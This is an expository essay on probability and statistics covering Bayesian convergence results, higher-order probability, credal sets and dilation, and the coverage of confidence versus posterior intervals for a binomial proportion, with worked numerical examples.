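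Both theorems assume that the agents update by the formula for conditional probability, and that the addition rule extends to infinitely many outcomes (countable additivity). Neither theorem puts a limit on how long convergence takes. The Blackwell–Dubins condition fails for the first and last systems in the table, because the last is certain that the long-run proportion will be exactly 0.5 and the first assigns that outcome zero probability.

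"Certain" here means certain according to the agent's own probabilities. The system with all its probability on 0.5 also satisfies Doob's theorem, and is sure that it will end up with the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a stronger result, which David Freedman proved in 1963 for trials with finitely many possible outcomes. If the trials are independent with a stable p, and the prior gives some probability to every interval around the true value, then the posterior converges on that value with probability 1, whatever the value is. The first three systems in the table all meet the condition on the prior. With infinitely many possible outcomes, however, the posterior from a typical prior does not converge on the truth for typical hypotheses.

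Belot objects that Bayesians have to be just as confident about hopeless problems as about easy ones. Suppose a system assigns a credence of 50% to the hypothesis that, from some point on, every result in an endless series will be positive. Conditional on that hypothesis, it assigns a probability of one half to the unbroken run starting with the first result, one quarter to its starting with the second, and so on. It treats all other results as tosses of a fair coin.

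If case 10 is negative, the system's credence in an endless run falls to about 0.1%. Eleven positives in a row then raise it to 57%. A negative at case 22 cuts it to about one in four million, but 23 more positives restore it to 57%. A malicious supplier of data could continue this pattern forever, and the system would never settle on an answer. Yet the system assigns zero probability to ever meeting such a series, because if these are coin tosses, the chance of the 11 positives was one in 2,048, the chance of the 23 was about one in eight million, and later runs would have to be longer still.

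Such series are not rare in every sense. Whatever the system has seen so far, the data could still continue in a way that keeps it swinging. Belot shows that for problems like this, if an agent stays open-minded, so that further data could always push its credence to either side of one half, it fails on a "typical" set of series. The word comes from topology, where a set is small, or "meagre", if it can be built from a countable number of sets, each of which further evidence could always rule out. The set of series on which the agent succeeds is small in this sense. The agent must still give it probability 1, and Belot calls this compulsory arrogance. (Dawid had raised a related worry about Bayesians who are sure in advance that their forecasts will prove calibrated.)

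How serious this is depends on whether we should expect topologically typical outcomes. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, explains that topological size is appealing because it doesn't depend on anyone's prior. But she also notes that the sequences of coin tosses in which the frequency of heads approaches one half form a meagre, or topologically small, set. Anyone who expected the topologically typical outcome would therefore expect a fair coin's frequency of heads not to approach one half. This seems a good reason not to treat "typical" as "likely", though it doesn't answer Belot's complaint that Bayesians cannot give failure any probability.

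Several philosophers have tried to answer that complaint. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that it loses most of its force if we think of convergence as learning from a large but finite number of observations. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, replies that Bayesians who reject countable additivity can doubt that they will converge. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) counters that some of the credences this permits are deceptive, and that calling them modest is at least problematic. Zaffora Blando keeps the framework and asks which problems cause the trouble. Success is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

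Freedman's result covers the diagnostic systems' estimation of a stable p, so Belot's example is no reason to distrust their estimates. It is a better reason to be suspicious of their certainty that a stable p exists, which came from assuming exchangeability rather than from the records.

### Whether the information fixes the number

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that probabilities are not physical properties. Jaynes called the contrary view the "mind projection fallacy", the mistake of treating one's own ignorance as a feature of nature. For example, a computer program can follow a deterministic rule and still produce data that look random, and someone who doesn't know the rule may never find it by collecting more data.

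However, Jaynes regarded probability theory as an extension of logic, so personal opinion had no place in it. As Costa puts it, two rational agents with the same information should ideally assign the same probabilities. On this view, at most one of the four systems in the table has the right credence for what it knows. (Jaynes also had a device, the A_p distribution, for recording how firmly the evidence supports a number.)

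Jaynes used the principle of maximum entropy to turn information into probabilities. The principle selects the least informative distribution compatible with what is known. When nothing favours one possibility over another, it gives them equal probabilities, which is the older principle of indifference. Those probabilities depend on what we count as the possibilities.

Suppose we know nothing about 11 patients except that each result will be positive or negative. We could treat all 2,048 possible sequences of results as equally probable. After seven positives in the first 10, the credence that the eleventh is positive is then 0.5, and no amount of data would change it. If we instead treat the 12 possible totals, from 0 to 11 positives, as equally probable, and the orders within each total as equally probable too, the credence is 0.667. Both choices treat the possibilities symmetrically. De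 Finetti asked "But which symmetry?" about such cases in the preface that Bayesian Spectacles reproduces.

A follower of Jaynes can reply that these are two different states of information. Equal probabilities for the sequences suit someone who is sure that one patient's result has no bearing on another's. A doctor who thinks the patients have something in common knows more than that, and should reject the 0.5. This is a fair answer, but it isn't enough to justify 0.667, because Jaynes himself held that the uniform prior is right only for someone who already knows that both results are possible. For someone who doesn't know that, he recommended a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.700 after seven positives in 10.

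## Whether one number is enough to state uncertainty

De Finetti and Jaynes disagreed about where a credence should come from, but either of them would give the doctor a single number, such as 0.667. The doctor can't tell from this number whether the system has seen 10 cases or 10,000. Some people think this doesn't matter, because a single probability is all anyone needs to act. Others would add a second number to show how far new evidence could move the first, or replace the single number with a set of probabilities.

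### The average is enough for a single bet

Suppose we have a fair coin and a trick coin. The trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and we consider these equally likely. A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. For the fair coin, it puts everything on 0.5. For the trick coin, it puts half on 0 and half on 1. To find the probability of heads on the first toss, we average:

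- Fair coin: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Trick coin: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

A bet on the first toss is therefore worth the same with either coin.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013, first published 1987) argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* that a consistent agent has to average over the possible values of a probability. Suppose a system thinks that p, the probability of a positive result, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, but gives 0.6 as its credence in a positive result. Based on its credence, it would sell a ticket that pays one dollar on a positive result for 60 cents. Based on the two possible values of p, which average 0.7, it would buy the same ticket back for 70 cents. A bookmaker could take 10 cents from it every time.

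The system makes the same decision whether it averages over p before or after calculating its expected gain. If it has a credence of 0.7 and pays 65 cents for the ticket, it expects to gain 5 cents. If it considers the two possibilities separately, it expects to gain 25 cents if p is 0.9 and lose 15 cents if p is 0.5, which averages to a gain of 5 cents. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, since we can always combine the two levels into one joint distribution. This also holds when the lower level consists of long-run frequencies, such as those of a loaded die, and the upper level consists of degrees of belief about them. Kyburg allows that keeping the levels separate may make some calculations easier.

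Savage had reached much the same view in 1954. He admitted that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that it was tempting to describe this feeling with second-order probabilities. But these can be averaged into an ordinary probability, which leaves us with a single number again. According to Kyburg, the only use Savage found for the feeling was in resolving inconsistent opinions, where we tend to give up the ones we feel unsure about.

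The two coins do differ in the probability of two heads in a row, which is one quarter for the fair coin and one half for the trick coin. After one head, the probability of another is still 0.5 for the fair coin but 1 for the trick coin. These are ordinary probabilities of outcomes, so a system that assigns a probability to every sequence of tosses can tell the coins apart without a second-order distribution. However, a doctor who hears only "0.667" doesn't have the system's other probabilities. The averaging argument shows that one probability distribution is enough for a system to reason with, but it justifies reporting a single number only to someone who has a single bet to make.

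### Whether a second level leads to a third

Savage also thought that second-order probabilities would lead to an endless hierarchy. If we need a second probability because we are unsure of the first, we are presumably unsure of the second as well. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) presents this as a dilemma. If the hierarchy ends in a definite set of probabilities, it is odd to be certain of those and uncertain of the ones below. If it doesn't end, some uncertainty remains unmeasured.

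This regress need not start for the diagnostic systems, because p is the long-run share of positives among similar patients, an unknown quantity like the height of a mountain. If a Beta(8, 4) and a Beta(80, 40) distribution over p seem equally plausible, a system can weight each by one half and add them to get a single distribution with the same mean of 0.667. Uncertainty about which distribution is right therefore reduces to one distribution over p, just as a distribution over p reduces to one probability when only the next case matters.

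The averaging is harder to defend when someone is unsure which credence their evidence warrants. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Dorst (2018) describes a person who should be 0.7 confident of a philosophical thesis, but should also give a probability of 0.75 to the claim that their evidence warrants 0.7 and 0.25 to the claim that it warrants only 0.6. The average of the warranted credences is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675, which is lower than the 0.7 confidence the person should have.

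In Dorst's model, the thesis has a probability of 0.8 if the evidence warrants 0.7, and 0.4 if the evidence warrants 0.6. Weighting these by 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.7, so the probabilities are consistent and Kyburg's bookmaker cannot exploit them. The averaging rule assumes that someone who learns that their evidence warrants 0.7 should then have a credence of exactly 0.7. Dorst argues that this seemingly natural principle is incompatible with being rationally unsure what one's evidence warrants.

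### Pearl's contingencies

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, also first published in 1987), the computer scientist Judea Pearl agrees that a single bet depends only on the average. Pearl also tries to explain why we feel sure of some probabilities and unsure of others. His explanation, which comes from de Finetti, is that we are unsure of a probability if we can think of other events, or "contingencies", that are fairly likely and would change it substantially.

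In Pearl's main example, someone has to give the probability that a football team will win. It is 0.4 if everything goes badly, and rises by 0.1 for each of three things that may go well: a star player escapes suspension (probability 0.4), the field is dry (probability 0.7), and the players get their bonus (probability 0.2). The overall probability of a win is 0.53, but it could range from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on these three factors, with a standard deviation of 0.078. If the person then learns that the star will play and hears a forecast that favours a wet field by a factor of four, the probability of a win becomes 0.56 and its standard deviation falls to 0.063.

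These figures follow from the probabilities already in the model, without an added second-order distribution. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) takes the same approach in probabilistic programming languages. Each higher-order probability is a conditional expectation that a program can calculate from the original model.

The spread depends on what we count as a contingency, which can be hard to decide. If a hidden bell will ring exactly when a fair coin lands heads, hearing it would move our credence in heads from 0.5 to 1, but knowing about the bell beforehand doesn't make us any less sure of the 0.5. Pearl therefore excludes the effects of an event and counts only its direct causes, along with the direct causes of anything we have already observed. It also isn't obvious which causes to include. A model that included the coin's exact speed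 and position would give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for each starting condition, so someone who didn't know those conditions would have no confidence in the 0.5. Pearl leaves such details out because people don't normally expect to find evidence about them.

Pearl accepts that two models with exactly the same probabilities can give different levels of confidence because their arrows from cause to effect point in different directions. This weakens the claim that ordinary probabilities already contain the spread, since we also have to decide which possible discoveries matter. For the diagnostic systems, the obvious choice is the value of p, and the spread after 10 cases is then 0.131, the standard deviation of the Beta(8, 4) distribution. If we chose the result of a perfect laboratory test instead, the credence would move to 0 or 1 no matter how many cases the system had already seen.

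### Weight of evidence and Jaynes's A_p

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of the evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, he wrote in 1921, but "something seems to have increased in either case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and another that nobody has tossed. We might give heads a probability of one half for both coins, even though we have a lot of evidence about the first and none about the second.

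A probability with more weight, meaning more evidence behind it, is usually more stable, but not always. Suppose a system starts with a uniform prior over p and sees nine negatives in a row, which leaves p with a standard deviation of 0.083. A surprising positive in the tenth case adds evidence but raises the standard deviation to 0.103, so the system is less sure where p lies.

Jaynes's A_p distribution describes stability directly. For any proposition A, such as "the next patient is positive", Jaynes defines a further proposition A_p that makes the probability of A equal to p, whatever other evidence E we have:

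P(A | A_p, E) = p

The system then spreads its belief over the possible values of p. The mean of this distribution is the ordinary probability of A, and its spread shows how easily new evidence could shift that probability. In Jaynes's example, someone could assign a probability of one half both to a penny landing heads and to there ever having been life on Mars. The distribution for the penny would have a sharp peak at 0.5, while the one for Mars would be broad, because a single discovery could change that person's mind.

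In a series of exchangeable trials, we can work out the size of the shift. Let m be the mean of the distribution over p and v its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The probability of a positive result is m, and the probability of two in a row is the average of p², which is m² + v. Dividing the second by the first gives the new credence after one positive result:

m + v/m

After one negative result, the credence is m − v/(1 − m). For the fair coin, v is 0 and the credence never moves. For the trick coin, m is 0.5 and v is 0.25, so one head moves the credence to 1. For the diagnostic systems, a negative result lowers the credence by 0.051 after 10 cases but by only 0.0007 after 1,000, which matches the earlier figures. The variance is therefore the right second number for anyone who wants to know how much the next case could change the credence.

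A statistician could object that this is ordinary hierarchical modelling under another name. Textbook methods already put a prior on an unknown parameter and update it, as Bayes did with the table. For exchangeable trials, de Finetti's representation theorem supplies the parameter. Replacing "the parameter equals p" with "A_p" changes none of the calculations.

I think this objection is right about coins and patients. A defender of Jaynes could reply that the device also covers single propositions like the one about Mars, for which there is no series of trials and no obvious parameter. The distribution can then summarize the evidence, so the system needn't store every detail. But this only works if the system also has the probability of each possible discovery given each value of p, which a broad curve over p doesn't contain. The definition also needs a restriction on E, because if E includes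 A itself, the probability of A has to be 1 and cannot be p.

### Wang's frequency and confidence

The computer scientist Pei Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, attaches two numbers to every statement in NARS, a reasoning program designed to work with too little knowledge and computing time. Let w⁺ be the amount of positive evidence for a statement and w the total amount of evidence. The two numbers are then:

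- frequency, f = w⁺/w
- confidence, c = w/(w + k)

Confidence, c, is the share of evidence the program already has, out of the total it would have after k more units arrived, where k is a constant. It is 0 when there is no evidence, rises as evidence comes in, and never reaches 1 for anything learned from experience. With k = 1, seven positives in 10 give f = 0.7 and c = 10/11, or about 0.909. With 700 positives in 1,000, f is still 0.7 but c is about 0.999.

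When the program has to bet, it combines the two numbers into one:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2

This moves the frequency towards one half, and moves it further when there is less evidence. With no evidence, e is 0.5. It is 0.682 after seven positives in 10, and 0.700 after 700 in 1,000. A larger k makes the program more cautious. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" with no best value.

Substituting the definitions of f and c gives e = (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k). This equals the credence of a Bayesian who starts with a Beta(k/2, k/2) prior. With k = 2, that prior is uniform, and seven positives in 10 give 0.667. Wang notes the similarity, but says that NARS makes no reference to a "real probability" and does not assume that frequencies have a limit.

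The second number is useful for pooling evidence from two sources. In Wang's example, one source has seen 10 crows, nine of them black, and another has seen four different crows, three of them black. Together they have seen 14 crows, 12 of them black, a frequency of 0.857. This can't be calculated from the frequencies 0.9 and 0.75 alone. If the second source had seen 100 crows, 75 of them black, its frequency would still be 0.75, but the pooled frequency would be 84/110, or 0.764.

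The program can recover the number of crows behind each statement from its confidence, because c/(1 − c) equals w/k. With k = 1, a confidence of 10/11 corresponds to 10 crows and a confidence of 4/5 to 4. The program can then add the counts, which gives a frequency of 6/7 and a confidence of 14/15. Adding them is valid only if the sources have no crows in common. If the program detects an overlap, it keeps the statement with the higher confidence.

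Wang also expresses the two numbers as a range. If the next k units of evidence are all negative, the frequency will fall to w⁺/(w + k), and if they are all positive, it will rise to (w⁺ + k)/(w + k). For seven positives in 10 and k = 1, these lower and upper frequencies are 0.636 and 0.727. This range describes only what one more case could do, so it is not a confidence interval, and later cases could move the frequency anywhere between 0 and 1. After seeing these 10 cases, a system that started from a uniform prior would give only a 26% probability that p lies in the range.

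Wang rejects second-order probabilities partly because they don't allow pooling, and partly because of the regress. Confidence avoids the regress because its current value, c, determines its later values. After k more units of evidence, it will be 1/(2 − c), whatever the evidence shows. The complaint about pooling is fair if the second-order probability is a single number, such as an 80% chance that the frequency is right, but it doesn't apply to a full distribution over p. Two Bayesians who started from a uniform prior would have Beta(10, 2) and Beta(4, 2) distributions after seeing the two groups of crows. They could recover the counts from these and agree on Beta(13, 3).

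Confidence also depends only on the amount of evidence. Five positives in 10 and 10 positives in 10 both give c = 0.909, although the standard deviation of p, starting from a uniform prior, is 0.139 for the first and 0.077 for the second. Wang says that a judgement with higher confidence is harder to change, but not necessarily more accurate. A doctor who saw "confidence 0.999" on a screen would probably think it meant the judgement was more accurate.

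### Reporting a set of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that a rational agent often shouldn't have a single credence. Levi represented an opinion by a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and allowed the agent to calculate expected values with any distribution in it. The whole set is the agent's opinion, not a list of candidates for a real opinion that the agent can't identify. Levi wrote that refusing to give a number may reflect a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

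The statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as prices. The lower probability of a positive result is the highest price an agent would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the result is positive. The upper probability is the lowest price at which the agent would sell such a ticket. An agent whose lower and upper probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8 would neither buy nor sell at prices between 60 and 80 cents. *Imprecise Probability I*, an online introduction, compares this gap to the bid-ask spread in a market. For a credal set, the lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities of the result among the set's members.

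Walley also derived a range from data. The system starts with every Beta prior equivalent to s earlier cases, however those cases are split between positives and negatives. After m positives in n cases, the credence that the next case will be positive ranges from m/(n + s) to (m + s)/(n + s). Wang points out that these bounds equal the lower and upper frequencies in NARS if s equals k.

| Evidence | Single credence (uniform prior) | Wang's pair (k = 1) | Walley's range (s = 1) |
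|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.500 | f undefined, c = 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 7 positive of 10 | 0.667 | f = 0.7, c = 0.909 | 0.636 to 0.727 |
| 700 positive of 1,000 | 0.700 | f = 0.7, c = 0.999 | 0.699 to 0.700 |

The case for credal sets is most persuasive when there is very little evidence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This doesn't seem to justify a credence of exactly 0.4, say, that the next object will be toothpaste. But someone with a single credence always has a price at which they would take either side of a bet, so they can't stay out of it.

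Defenders of single numbers reply that 0.5 is a good way to suspend judgement about a coin. This doesn't help much with the bag, where we can't use symmetry to choose a number. It also means we report the same 0.5 for a coin we know nothing about as for a coin we know is fair.

Some common preferences don't fit any single assignment of probabilities. In an example due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they consider red more probable. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. With a suitable decision rule, a credal set in which the probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3 can account for both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people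 suspect that anyone offering them a bet has some advantage. Some experiments have also found these preferences to be less common than usually supposed.

The width of a range is an unreliable guide to the weight of evidence. If two equally trustworthy witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, we have more evidence than before, but our range may well be wide. A credal set can also be too broad to learn from. If it contains every possible credence in a hypothesis, from 0 to 1, then evidence that doesn't settle the matter changes the individual credences, but the set still runs from 0 to 1. Walley's method avoids this because no prior in the set counts for more than s cases. Walley accepted that a completely empty opinion would stay empty, and recommended starting with a nearly empty one.

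### When learning widens the range

Dilation is a stranger problem. A credal set can give an event a precise probability before an observation and a wide range afterward, whatever the observation turns out to be. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone knows whether a claim X is true, and you know nothing about X. They paint over the markings on a fair coin, then write whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They toss the coin, and you see "X" facing up.

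Before the toss, every member of your credal set gave heads a probability of one half. Now the coin shows heads only if X is true. Consider a member that gave X a probability of x:

P(heads | "X" is up) = ½x / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x

Each member now gives heads the probability it gave X, so a member that gave X 0.9 now gives heads 0.9. Since you knew nothing about X, your range for heads has widened from exactly one half to everything between 0 and 1. If "not X" had come up, a member that gave X a probability of x would now give heads 1 − x, and the range would be just as wide.

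White finds this absurd. Seeing "X" doesn't seem to tell you anything about how the coin landed. And if you know that your range will be 0 to 1 whichever side comes up, it seems you should already have that range now. Someone with a single credence in X avoids this problem. If that credence is one half, their credence in heads stays at one half. Otherwise, their two possible new credences in heads average to one half.

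The usual answer is that the observation is irrelevant only for someone who gives X a probability of exactly one half, which you have declined to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares you to a group of people with different opinions about X, who all agree on heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, without any of them being unreasonable. It adds that the two possible states of opinion after the toss differ, even though the range for heads is the same in both, because a member who gives heads 0.9 if "X" comes up gives it 0.1 if "not X" does. On this account, White's argument mistakenly treats the range as the whole of your opinion.

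This seems to me to rescue the credal set, but it makes the range less useful as a report. A doctor who receives "between 0.2 and 0.9" cannot tell whether the system lacks evidence or has just received evidence that means different things under different members of the set. Dilation also undermines a result I. J. Good proved in 1967, which is roughly that someone with a single credence should always expect to benefit from free information, though Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that part of it survives.

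### When the set gives no answer

A credal set may also leave a decision open. If treatment is the better choice under one probability distribution in the set but not under another, the set ranks neither option above the other. Supporters regard this as honest, since the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Elga argued that it can lead to plainly bad choices. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other:

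| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

If your probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$10 to $15. You may refuse either A or B when considering it separately, but if you refuse both, you give up a guaranteed $5. Anyone with a single credence would accept at least one of the bets, because the two expected values always add up to $5, so at least one is positive.

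Elga originally claimed that no rule for choosing with credal sets could forbid refusing both bets. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele object that this rule has odd consequences in other problems, and think that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets. I find this hard to accept for someone who knows that both bets are coming, since the result of taking both is certain, but easier to accept for someone who doesn't know about B when they turn down A.

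The regress also affects ranges. If the evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 0.667, it is hard to see how it could justify a range with ends at exactly 0.636 and 0.727. In Walley's method, the ends depend on s, and s = 2 would give 0.583 to 0.750 instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, just as someone calculating the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. Giving each member of the set its own probability would blur the ends, but if the agent then used those probabilities to make decisions in the ordinary way, they would average out to a single number again.

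## Confidence intervals and posterior intervals computed from the same data

Walley's range describes credences about the next case, but statisticians more often report a range for p itself. This is either a confidence interval, which comes with a guarantee about repeated samples, or a posterior interval, which contains a stated share of the posterior probability. Both usually have a stated level of 95%, and their endpoints are often nearly the same, although the 95% has a different meaning in each.

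### Neyman's construction

Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) treats the quantity to be estimated as an unknown constant, like the 1,000th decimal of π. On this view, the probability that the constant lies in a given range is either 0 or 1. But the data vary from sample to sample, and so do any limits calculated from them. We can therefore ask how probable it is that the limits will enclose the constant.

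For a record of 10 cases, the construction works like this:

1. Take one possible value of p and work out how probable it makes each number of positives from 0 to 10.
2. Choose a set of results whose total probability is at least 95%. Neyman calls this the region of acceptance for that p.
3. Do the same for every other value of p between 0 and 1.
4. Collect the data. The confidence interval consists of every p whose region contains the observed result.

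There are many ways to choose the regions. Clopper and Pearson's "exact" method, from 1934, excludes a result from the region for p if the probability under p of a result at least that high, or of one at least that low, is below 2.5%.

| If p is | Accepted numbers of positives | Their total probability | Is 7 accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 to 6 | 98.9% | No |
| 0.50 | 2 to 8 | 97.9% | Yes |
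| 0.70 | 4 to 10 | 98.9% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 7 to 10 | 98.7% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 8 to 10 | 98.8% | No |

The exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.348 to 0.933, because seven positives is an accepted result for every p in that range. The probability of seven or more positives is 2.5% when p is 0.348, and the probability of seven or fewer is 2.5% when p is 0.933.

To see why the procedure works, suppose that p is really 0.5. The interval will contain 0.5 whenever the number of positives is between 2 and 8, which happens 97.9% of the time. The same argument applies to any other p, always with a figure of at least 95%, and it doesn't need a prior. (The figure usually exceeds 95% because the number of positives has to be whole.)

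Neyman advised statisticians to collect the data, calculate the limits, and state that the constant lies between them. Someone who always does this with 99% intervals will be correct about 99% of the time in the long run, even if every problem is different. But if the limits in one problem turn out to be 1 and 2, Neyman considered it obvious that the probability of the constant lying between them is not 99%.

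Neyman compares the statistician to the organizer of a game of chance in which the bank has the same chance of winning whatever the gambler bets on. The gambler's choice corresponds to the unknown constant, and a win for the bank corresponds to a correct statement. Knowing where the roulette ball stopped doesn't help the bank's owner guess how the gamblers had bet. In the same way, Neyman's theory supports no further conclusion about the constant once the sample has been observed.

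### Reading an interval off a posterior

A Bayesian system computes its interval from the posterior alone. After seven positives in 10, a uniform prior gives the Beta(8, 4) distribution. The usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end and runs from 0.390 to 0.891. The system can report a 95% probability that p lies in this range. Neyman would not say that about the confidence interval from 0.348 to 0.933.

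This probability depends on the prior. A system that started from a Beta(20, 20) prior would report a range of about 0.40 to 0.67, which excludes the observed proportion of 0.7.

Neyman accepted that Bayes's theorem solves the problem perfectly when the unknown quantity varies at random and we know its distribution, but he thought this was very rare. If we don't know the distribution and assume a uniform prior instead, the resulting probabilities need not match any frequency. He still considered this procedure justifiable under other theories of probability, such as Harold Jeffreys's, and thought the choice between consistent theories was a matter of personal taste.

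Both kinds of interval also depend on the model, which here assumes that the results are independent and share the same p. If the 1,000 records were 10 patients' results copied 100 times each, either method would give a range of about 0.67 to 0.73, but the evidence would justify only the much wider range for 10 cases.

### From 10 cases to 1,000

Most textbooks teach a simpler confidence interval, based on the fact that proportions in large samples approximately follow a normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed proportion and n the number of cases, the 95% interval is

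p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For seven positives in 10, the standard error is 0.145, so the interval is 0.7 ± 0.284. A method Edwin Wilson published in 1927 also keeps every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion, but calculates the standard error from that p instead of from p̂.

| Method | 7 positive of 10 | 700 positive of 1,000 | 0 positive of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0.416 to 0.984 | 0.672 to 0.728 | 0 to 0 |
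| Wilson | 0.397 to 0.892 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0 to 0.161 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0 to 0.168 |
| Posterior from a uniform prior | 0.390 to 0.891 | 0.671 to 0.728 | 0.001 to 0.161 |

With 10 cases, the exact interval is 0.585 wide and the posterior interval is 0.500 wide. With 1,000 cases, the four intervals are the same to within about 0.001.

The two intervals become more similar as cases accumulate, partly because the prior matters less. After 10 cases, the uniform prior moves the posterior mean away from the observed proportion by 0.033, about a quarter of the posterior's standard deviation. After 1,000 cases, it moves the mean by only 0.0004, about 3% of the standard deviation. The posterior also becomes more symmetrical and closer to a normal distribution.

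The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise. (Its second name belongs to the same Richard von Mises who defended the frequency view.) For large n, the posterior is approximately normal, with its centre at the estimate that makes the data most probable, which here is p̂. Its variance is approximately p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true value. The normal formula uses almost the same curve, so a 95% posterior interval will capture the true p in about 95% of repeated samples. The theorem has several conditions:

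- The model is correct, and the observations are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and the probabilities it gives change smoothly with them.
- Enough data would distinguish the true value from the alternatives.
- The true value is not at the edge of the possible range, so p cannot be exactly 0 or 1.
- The prior has a continuous, positive density around the true value.

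A system with all its prior probability on 0.5 fails the last condition. If the model is wrong, the posterior may still become normal, but its width can be wrong, and a 95% interval then doesn't have 95% coverage. The theorem doesn't specify how many cases are enough. With the Beta(20, 20) prior, the interval after 700 positives in 1,000 is 0.664 to 0.720, still noticeably lower than the others.

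### No positives in 20 cases

Suppose a system has seen 20 cases, none of them positive. The observed proportion is 0, so the normal approximation gives a confidence interval of 0 ± 0. Taken at face value, this means a positive result is impossible. But if the true probability of a positive were 0.1, there would still be a 12% chance of 20 negatives in a row.

When all 20 results are negative, the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of p, the probability of a positive, at which that outcome has a probability of 2.5%. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.168. A uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 21) posterior, whose 97.5th percentile is 0.161.

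The posterior interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so it starts at 0.001 and, oddly, excludes 0, the value that fits the data best. We could instead take the 95% of the posterior nearest to 0, which runs from 0 to 0.133. The prior also matters a good deal. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. With that prior, the upper limit is 0.117, with 2.5% of the posterior above it.

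The same thing happens in tests of language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) plots intervals for models' accuracy on a 20-question test of tool use. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula.) Some of the normal intervals have zero width, and others extend outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, 9 correct answers out of 10 would give an upper limit of 1.086.

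### A 95% interval that covers p 65% of the time

The normal formula can also fail when its intervals look reasonable. Suppose p is 0.9 and a system collects 10 cases. The formula's coverage is the total probability of the results whose interval contains 0.9.

| Positives of 10 | Normal "95%" interval | Contains 0.9? | Probability if p is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 1 | No | 34.9% |
| 9 | 0.714 to 1.086 | Yes | 38.7% |
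| 8 | 0.552 to 1.048 | Yes | 19.4% |
| 7 | 0.416 to 0.984 | Yes | 5.7% |
| 6 | 0.296 to 0.904 | Yes | 1.1% |
| 5 or fewer | Ends at 0.810 or lower | No | 0.2% |

The four rows marked "Yes" add up to about 65%. Nearly all the failures come from the record with 10 positives, for which the formula gives an interval of zero width.

This problem doesn't reliably disappear with more data or when p is near one half. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage for many values of p and n. When p is 0.5, the normal 95% interval has a coverage of 95.1% with 17 cases but only 91.9% with 40. With 100 cases, the coverage is 95.2% if p is 0.106 and 91.1% if p is 0.107.

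The largest drop occurs when p is 0.005, where coverage is 94.5% with 591 cases but 79.2% with 592. The interval from a record with exactly one positive just reaches 0.005 with 591 cases but ends slightly below it with 592. Such a record has a probability of about 15%, so coverage falls by about that much.

Textbooks often advise using the formula only when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check this without knowing p. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee accurate coverage. When p is 0.5 and n is 40, both numbers are 20, yet the interval still contains p less often than its stated confidence level.

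For 40 cases or fewer, they recommend either Wilson's interval or the posterior interval from the Jeffreys prior. For more than 40, they suggest a simple correction by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull. For a 95% interval, this amounts to adding two positives and two negatives to the record before applying the normal formula. They consider the exact method "wastefully conservative" for most purposes because its intervals are wider than necessary. They recommend a Bayesian interval mainly for a frequentist reason, its good coverage.

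### Coverage for every p, or on average

A confidence procedure guarantees that, for every value of p,

P(interval contains p | p) ≥ 0.95

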